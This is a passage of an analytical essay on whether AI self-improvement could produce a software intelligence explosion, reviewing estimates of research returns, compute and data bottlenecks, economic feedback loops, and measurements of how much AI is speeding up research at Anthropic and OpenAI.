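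|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at a fixed level of ability (OpenAI) | 16 months | 1.7 times | 0.75 |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 2.5 times | 1.33 |
| Training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 9 months | 2.5 times | 1.35 |
| Training efficiency of recent AI (Epoch AI) | 8 to 9 months | 2.5 to 2.8 times | 1.33 to 1.5 |
| The same, with gains made after the main training | 6 months | 4 times | 2 |
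| Usefulness, measured in copies of the old AI | 3 months | 16 times | 4 |

The implied r rises from 0.75 to 4 without any change in research effort. Most of this spread comes from measuring different things. OpenAI measured how much less computing power it took to reach the same modest ability, whereas the last row also includes gains in what the best systems can do. Two people may therefore agree about the facts even if one believes that software improves threefold every year and the other believes that it improves sixteenfold.

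Forecasting an explosion, though, requires a measure that rises in proportion to the research the AI can do. An estimate based only on the cost of running AI leaves out the value of smarter researchers. The sixteenfold figure includes that value, but relies on a guess about how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

Progress in algorithms is also hard to measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold in seven years. They warn that a fuller measure would include the tasks people want AI to do and account for improvements that work better in larger systems. In September 2026, they still ranked the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns. Outsiders can measure published methods, but a company's best methods may be secret.

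### What counts as research effort

Research effort is at least as hard to measure as software. In a young field, a narrow count of researchers usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller number. Suppose the number of people working on language models doubles four times, from 100 to 1,600, while the number working on all AI doubles twice, from 10,000 to 40,000. If software has doubled four times, r is 1 by the narrow count and 2 by the broad one. The narrow count leaves out people elsewhere in AI whose discoveries helped language models, while the broad one includes people whose work made no difference to them.

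The number of researchers is also a poor measure of how much research they can do. New recruits may be less able than existing researchers, so doubling the staff may less than double the work. In that case, effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Growing computing power biases the estimate upward instead. Researchers who can run more experiments each year may make more progress even if nobody joins them, and if only headcount is counted, all of that progress is attributed to people.

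*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* shows how much the role of computing power could matter. It uses estimates, based on AI companies, that software improves about threefold a year while staff grow about 2.3-fold and computing power about 3.7-fold. Dividing growth in software by growth in staff gives an r of about 1.3. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input, the effective returns are about a third as high, or below 1. The essay proposes testing such assumptions by, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

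Experiments would help because historical data may never settle the question. Erdil and colleagues examined 66 years of data on American research and productivity that Bloom and colleagues had used. Research effort and productivity mostly rose together, but many other things changed over that period too. Even if research effort had no effect on productivity, a relationship at least this strong would appear about 13 percent of the time. The data alone are therefore only weak evidence that more research caused productivity growth.

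This weakens the estimate of 0.3 for the American economy, which sceptics might otherwise cite against an explosion. The estimate is still useful if we have other reasons to believe that research drives productivity, which seems reasonable. But AI researchers have far fewer years of data than economists, and their field has changed much more in that time.

### Do rising budgets rule out an explosion?

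In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that companies' rising spending on AI refutes the self-improvement mechanism that Good and Bostrom described. If AI were improving itself, he argues, each improvement should take less human effort and computing power. But he reports that yearly research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

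The test scores are weak evidence, because a model that already scores 90 percent can't gain another 16 points, however much better it gets. The spending figures are more relevant, but we can't calculate r from them without knowing how much the software improved. Spending rose 4.8-fold in those five years, which is about 2.3 doublings. That makes r about 2.9 if software doubled every nine months, or 6.7 times in total, but about 0.9 if it doubled only twice.

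This calculation treats spending as research effort, but El Louadi's figures may include a lot of money that didn't go into research, because they come from firms such as PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies. Even accurate figures for research spending wouldn't make the argument work, because growth in effort alone doesn't determine r. In the example of the company that tripled its staff every year, effort rose just as fast whether r was 0.63 or 1.26.

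El Louadi's claim that no intelligence explosion had happened by November 2025 is better supported. If AI had already been doing nearly all the research with an r above 1, companies could have kept up the pace without larger budgets. But they might still have spent more, because research with high returns is worth paying for. Growing budgets are therefore weak evidence about whether self-improvement has begun, and even weaker evidence about whether it would work.

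### Papers with more authors and more references

*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looks for signs of growing difficulty in the research papers themselves. It examines 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-established AI journals and conferences, along with 1,422 widely cited preprints. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose over time, and they rose faster among the preprints. Studies of mathematics and economics have found the same pattern, which the essay attributes to the burden of knowledge.

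A commenter suggested that academic customs might explain most of this, because graduate students now need to publish more papers and can do so by joining each other's projects. The commenter also thought the number of AI papers was probably growing faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. The essay's author conceded that the original wording was too strong, and now considers the findings weak evidence for a conclusion that was already likely for other reasons.

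More authors per paper might mean that ideas are getting harder to find, but even strong evidence of such a rise would be little help in estimating r, because we also need to know how much each paper improves the software. Changing customs about who is listed as an author could also distort the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, who measure effort by counting authors. If papers now list people whom earlier papers would only have thanked, the number of authors has grown faster than the research effort, and r is higher than they estimate.

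### Why r may not stay the same

Even a perfect estimate of r for the past might not hold during an explosion, because some of the largest gains happen only once. Stockfish's switch to using a neural network is an example. Suppose that research effort on a program doubles five times while its efficiency doubles ten times, which gives an r of 2. If six of those ten doublings came from one discovery that can't be repeated, the other four give an r of only 0.8. But leaving out every large discovery would make r too low if researchers keep making new ones.

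AI may also use up easy discoveries before it can do research alone. Davidson and Houlden concede that if the first fully independent AI researcher could make progress 30 times as fast as today, earlier systems might already have made it 10 times as fast. Those systems would have found many of the easiest improvements, leaving fewer to drive an explosion. Davidson and Houlden still reached the same broad conclusions in a version of the simulation where AI's help grows gradually.

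Software improvements must have a limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. To estimate how far away that limit is, Davidson and Houlden first compare how efficiently AI and people learn. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10^28 operations, and that a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement. Since both numbers are uncertain, they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold improvement.

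They then guess that the best possible software could learn between 10,000 and 10 billion times as efficiently as a person, because people spend only a small part of their lives studying any one subject, often learn from poor material, and share what they learn through slow conversation. This guess is the least certain part of their analysis. Together, the two steps leave room for software to become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient. The largest gain Epoch AI has measured in the efficiency of training a language model is only about a hundredfold in three years.

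Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero when software hits its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. This is much less dramatic than if r stayed at 1.2, which would bring ten years of progress in ten months. But r might instead stay high until software is close to its limit. We can't tell from past data on AI how r will fall, because the data come from a period when software was probably still far from any limit.

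## Whether compute, data and experiments hold AI research back

Even if r for AI software is above 1, self-improvement accelerates only if research effort grows along with the software. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computing power for ten large experiments a month. If a million AI researchers replace them, the company can still run only ten a month. How much faster the AI researchers make progress depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

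### Substitutes and complements

In home heating, gas and electricity are *substitutes*, because a household with plenty of one can manage without the other. Taxis and drivers are *complements*, because a firm with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh taxi. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Suppose that researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will rely a little more on computers, and σ is the percentage by which its computing power per researcher rises. The inputs count as substitutes if σ is above 1 and as complements if it is below 1. The usual formula is

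research effort = [γK^θ + (1 − γ)L^θ]^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of thinking that people or AIs do, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. Jones combines research tasks the same way, and his main case of θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of thinking and computing power, and both have equal weight. The table shows how research effort changes if the thinking multiplies and computing power stays fixed.

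| σ | Research effort with 100 times the thinking | With 10,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 50 | 5,000 |

At a σ of 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in thinking almost doubles research effort, and the second adds only 1 percent.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and r must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r is higher, because research effort grows more slowly than the amount of thinking. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which means that even percentage improvements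 get easier to find as the technology advances. But then a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### One set of records, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and the computing power used in training. If σ is high, companies should have bought much more computing power per employee as chips got cheaper relative to pay.

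In the first version, the inputs are staff and raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. In the second version, the inputs are staff and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would be useless without extra experiments.

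The records of one imaginary company can support both answers. Over several years, the price of computing power halves, pay doubles, and the company's largest models come to need 100 times as much computing power. The company keeps the same number of staff and runs the same number of full-size experiments.

- Computing power has become four times cheaper relative to pay, and the company uses 100 times as much of it per person. It seems to have responded very strongly to the change in prices, which implies a σ of about 3.3.
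- Each full-size experiment costs 50 times as much as before, or 25 times as much relative to pay, yet the company runs just as many per person. It seems unable to replace experiments with people, which implies a σ of 0.

The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu note that allowing for the size of those models changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

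Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which final training runs took only 10 percent of the computing power for research and development and experiments took the rest. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

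The first estimate is also fragile. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold.

### Making experiments go further

One reply is that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. If one in twenty of a company's experiments leads to an improvement, researchers who could always pick the successful ones in advance would make progress twenty times as fast with the same chips. To go any faster, they would also need to find experiments that taught them more.

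Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report comparisons by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. These figures don't show how many experiments the better decisions would save.

Researchers can also test ideas on small models and predict how they would work on large ones. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would have used for one. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To stop compute from holding research back, AI researchers would have to keep learning more from smaller and smaller runs.

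Small training runs can mislead researchers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to work out how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data. They recommended too little data, partly because their models were so small. The Chinchilla study, which used larger models, corrected the mistake in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023.

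Cheap experiments don't guarantee rapid progress either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that a shortage of good ideas, rather than of chips, held them back.

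Experiments also take time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that an explosion could come later if researchers can't do all their work in parallel. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the one before, there can be only twelve rounds a year, however many AI researchers there are. Smaller experiments would help here too, because they finish sooner.

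### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

How useful small experiments are depends on whether better algorithms help small and large models equally. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without them.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations they tested made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

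Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more at larger scales. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which appeared in 2017 and replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the Transformer's advantage more than doubles with each tenfold increase in its computing power.

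Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 2023 budgets, which gave a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to Transformers and the later Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. But 2023 budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than the experiments' budgets, so small errors in the curves change the total a lot. If the difference between the slopes of the two curves were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to almost 36,000.

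This makes it harder to predict from past progress what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power then grows a hundredfold, the advantage rises to a factor of 40 without further research. Someone who attributed the whole gain to researchers would overestimate what they could have achieved on the original chips. The researchers would still have gained the initial factor of ten, so fixed computing power would slow this kind of progress but not stop it.

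The choice of comparison can make stalled progress look exponential. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps using the same improved Transformer but trains it with more computing power every year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

These results are some evidence against Byrnes's expectation that a small team will leap ahead with very little computing power, because progress in small models has been slow. But he expects the leap to come from a different kind of AI, and experiments on language models are weak evidence about how that kind would scale.

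Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. Researchers may have rejected such an algorithm years ago, when nobody had enough chips to discover its advantage. If AI researchers found it now, capability could jump in a large company because the chips to exploit it would already be there, a kind of hardware overhang.

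### When better algorithms run out of computing power

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how scale could stop a software explosion. Economists usually assume that capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Doubling either one then doubles capability. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, because beyond that point there isn't enough computing power to use them. The table shows both formulas with T fixed at 100.

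| A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

Once A reaches 100, capability stays at 10,000, which is T², even if AI researchers improve the algorithms another ten-thousandfold. The two formulas agree until then. If computing power has always stayed ahead of the algorithms, we can't tell from past growth in capability which formula is right, and the difference would appear only after computing power stopped growing.

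Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that self-improvement would stall like this. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected more chips every year, and they had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists use the term *directed technical change* for inventing things to suit whichever inputs are scarce or plentiful.

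We don't know how many such methods exist. The slow progress in small models might mean that the methods are rare, or that the best-funded researchers were working on something else. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms could support a plausible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

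### Tasks that only people can do

Human time could also remain scarce if AI can do most but not all research tasks. In Jones's model, even infinitely capable AI speeds up research by only a finite factor as long as people keep a fixed share of the tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lets this share shrink as AI improves and asks whether it shrinks quickly enough.

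Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The table applies the model's formula to a laboratory with 100 human researchers and a σ of 0.5 between tasks. Each entry is the laboratory's total research effort, measured in human researchers.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | AI does the work of 900 people | Of 9,000 people | Of 90,000 people |
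|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 |
| 25% | 800 | 1,450 | 1,580 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5,260 | 9,170 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 84,100 |

Making AI more efficient and teaching it more tasks both raise research effort, but neither can replace the other for long. If people must do half of the tasks, making AI a hundred times as efficient raises research effort by only 11 percent. If AI does the work of 900 people and its efficiency stays the same, research effort stops rising after AI has learned 90 percent of the tasks, because learning more tasks only spreads the same chips over more work.

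An explosion in this model therefore has two conditions:

1. Doubling all the research ever done must at least double AI's efficiency.
2. It must also at least double the human limit, which is the most research the laboratory could do if it had unlimited AI labour.

Exactly doubling would give steady growth, so an explosion needs slightly more than a doubling. The human limit is L / h^(1/(1−σ)), where L is the number of human researchers and h is the share of tasks that only they can do. With 100 researchers and a σ of 0.5, the limit is 10,000 when h is 10 percent. If h falls to 5 percent, the same people have half as many tasks to do, and the limit rises to 40,000. An explosion could still happen if some tasks always required people, as long as the share of those tasks kept shrinking fast enough.

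Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses *time horizons* to estimate the share that people still do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Tadepalli assumes that AI learns shorter tasks before longer ones and that research tasks vary in length in the same way as METR's. On the central estimate, each time the time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the recent growth in time horizons to better software, and counts only that part.

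The estimated return is 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, just above it. The plausible ranges are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion.

Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this growth. Used alone, they would give returns from about 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest estimate includes only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' work that don't depend on scale. That is probably too strict for a company that already has an enormous stock of chips, since it would still benefit from methods that work best at large scale.

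The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because a short research task can be hard for AI if it requires judgement that nobody can easily check. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and a severe shortage for either could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. On the other hand, the model gives little weight to the possibility of AI becoming much better than any person at choosing what to investigate.

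### Running short of data

AI researchers might also lack data to train their successors. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's 2025 argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, much of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from filtering out bad text before training and paying for specially made examples afterwards. Self-improvement would then depend on whether AI researchers could keep producing better data.

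Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering data probably brings only a one-time gain. The supply of specially made data may be easier to increase, and AI could help by designing exercises that reward a model for correct answers. They also cite an opposing view that most progress in algorithms makes better use of existing data, which keeps data from becoming a bottleneck.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of better data, but their results allow a rough estimate of it. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times their total of 3,360. If better data explained that entire gap, it would account for only about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They also cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency. This is evidence against Millidge's claim for the early stages of training.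 It is much weaker evidence about the specially made data that developers use later, which may make a model much more useful without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

A shortage of data might affect some abilities far more than others. A computer can generate millions of programming exercises and check the answers itself, but it can't generate reliable records of how patients respond to an untried drug. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow range of abilities. AI can keep improving itself with only the abilities useful for AI research, so it could become extraordinarily good at optimising algorithms while remaining mediocre at much else. It might then discover a way to learn from far less data, which would spread the acceleration to other fields.

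Even within AI research, uneven progress could end an acceleration, because the parts of training that AI can't improve would eventually account for most of the cost.

### Feedback through chips and the economy

The number and quality of chips don't have to stay fixed for long. AI can help engineers design better chips, help factories produce more of them, and earn the money to pay for both. Forethought judges that feedback through software has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 65 percent for feedback through better chip technology and about 80 percent for feedback through chip production. These figures are judgements, and they reflect how more chips would relieve several of the shortages that could stop a software explosion.

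*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models how such loops reinforce each other. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

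In the version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the loops can accelerate progress together even if none could alone, because their strengths add up. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, where 1 is the threshold for acceleration. If the money AI earns adds 0.2 by paying for more training and another 0.2 by paying for more experiments, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article in World Commerce Review, states the condition in terms of money, as a requirement that every dollar spent on running AI eventually bring back more than a dollar of output.

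Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Factories have to make new chips, and large data centres need buildings and electricity. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips constant for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power is doubling about every seven months. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, however, software being improved by AI researchers at first doubles in usefulness about every 11 days. Politics can cause further delays. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

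Funding may increase faster than construction. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, so a company can buy chips before its AI has earned enough to pay for them. Investors who foresaw an acceleration could therefore speed up the loop, but they could also withdraw their money if progress disappointed them.

Feedback through chips and the economy is therefore a good reason to expect AI capability to rise steeply over several years, even if software alone can't sustain an explosion. But it gives little reason to expect a sudden jump, because each round of feedback takes months or years, and new factories and data centres are hard to hide.

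Capability could still jump if software got far ahead of chips. Under the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the level of algorithms and T is computing power, a company whose algorithms were far enough ahead would become a hundred times as capable when it got ten times as much computing power. If that computing power arrived gradually, capability would climb steeply. If the company instead switched on one enormous new data centre and trained its next model there, capability could leap from one model to the next, although the construction would have been visible for years.

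## How much AI speeds up AI research now

Self-improvement can accelerate only if better models add enough to research effort. How much they add is harder to measure than a company's staff or chips, because we would need to know what the same researchers would have achieved with the previous model.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated roughly how much model improvements must add to the speed of research for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. They concluded that the improvements were adding too little, though the amount seemed to be growing. Two months later METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Both conclusions could be right, since AI can double the speed of research without each gain leading to a larger one.

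### Once round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the responses round the feedback loop. For AI software the loop has three links, and progress accelerates by itself if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software) > 1

Suppose that making software 10 percent more efficient makes a model 20 percent more capable, and that this raises research effort by 8 percent. If the returns to research, r, are 1, the extra effort eventually makes the software another 8 percent more efficient. Each round's gain is 0.8 times the last (1 × 0.4 × 2), so the improvement fades. If the same model had raised research effort by 12 percent, the product would have been 1.2 and the gains would have grown.

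The condition avoids part of the dispute over how to measure intelligence. If we used a scale on which every gain in capability looked twice as large, capability would respond twice as strongly to software and research effort would respond half as strongly to capability, so the product of the two responses would stay the same.

### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data, a model's score rises by about 4.5 points when its training compute doubles, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the response is 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural log of software efficiency.

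The missing quantity, x, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition is then 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must exceed about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15 percent to meet the condition. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of software efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough for efficiency to double again in the same time.

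To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming assistant, Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it made them less productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. Reaching the threshold would take an almost twelvefold gain.

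This estimate combines a survey about one model with another model's score. The value of r is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast AI software improves, and the table shows how each would change the threshold if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
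| 1.5 times (training small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (training the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

If software really improves tenfold a year, 9 percent a point already meets the threshold. But research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while software efficiency only tripled, the threshold would rise to about 22 percent.

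### What a reported fourfold gain is worth

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, and other surveys give lower numbers. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

METR (2026) had already criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

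Even an accurate figure for people's productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making researchers four times as productive multiplies the total by only about 1.6.

Another of their methods starts from what companies spend on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that one more ECI point helps as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the model. If running those copies accounts for a tenth of research spending, one more point raises total effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. For one point to raise effort by 15 percent, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, even if a point is equivalent to 30 percent more copies.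 If it is equivalent to only 15 percent more, the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. We don't know how close companies are to these levels, because almost no data exist on this spending. The calculation also assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently.

But both methods could miss a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to increase as models improve, and observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average of 9 percent per point is consistent with such an increase. For example, if the first 8 of the 16 points made research only 1.1 times as productive and the next 8 raised this to 4 times, the later points would have added about 16 percent each, enough to cross the threshold.

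### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more direct measures of how much research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude if Claude takes the main role under human supervision. The figure depends on this definition and on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models.

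In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam points out that in the same data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

OpenAI grouped its internal research tasks by how long they would take a person. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. According to Naam, the models could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability over the first seven months of 2026, and July's results were similar to those for the whole period. Yet in September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security (2026) reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

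Naam compares these results with METR's time horizons. He uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five more ECI points roughly double the length of the tasks a model can do. By this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should be 80 percent reliable on tasks of about four hours, and GPT-6 Astra on tasks of about eleven hours. Four hours is 16 times as long as the 15 minutes that OpenAI measured on its own research. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the tests suggest. He warns that the two kinds of task differ, but thinks this can't explain the whole gap.

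He also estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the 9 percent calculation implies that it would have to be less than twice as strong. But if we use 3 percent, to allow for labour being only a third of research, the loop would have to be about five times as strong. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from whether we treat a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in research.

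OpenAI's data are good evidence that its models couldn't yet carry out a long research project by themselves. They are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, because AI can help a lot without completing tasks alone. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours on an experiment and now spends one hour correcting an AI that does the rest. The researcher is eight times as productive on that task, but OpenAI would count it as one that needed human help. The results could also stay flat while models improved, if researchers gave the better models harder tasks of the same length.

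### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR got better evidence from August to October 2026, when Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

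Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising. In September it found no sustained doubling of its pace. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

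METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this number very uncertain. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and in informal polls they estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the whole company.

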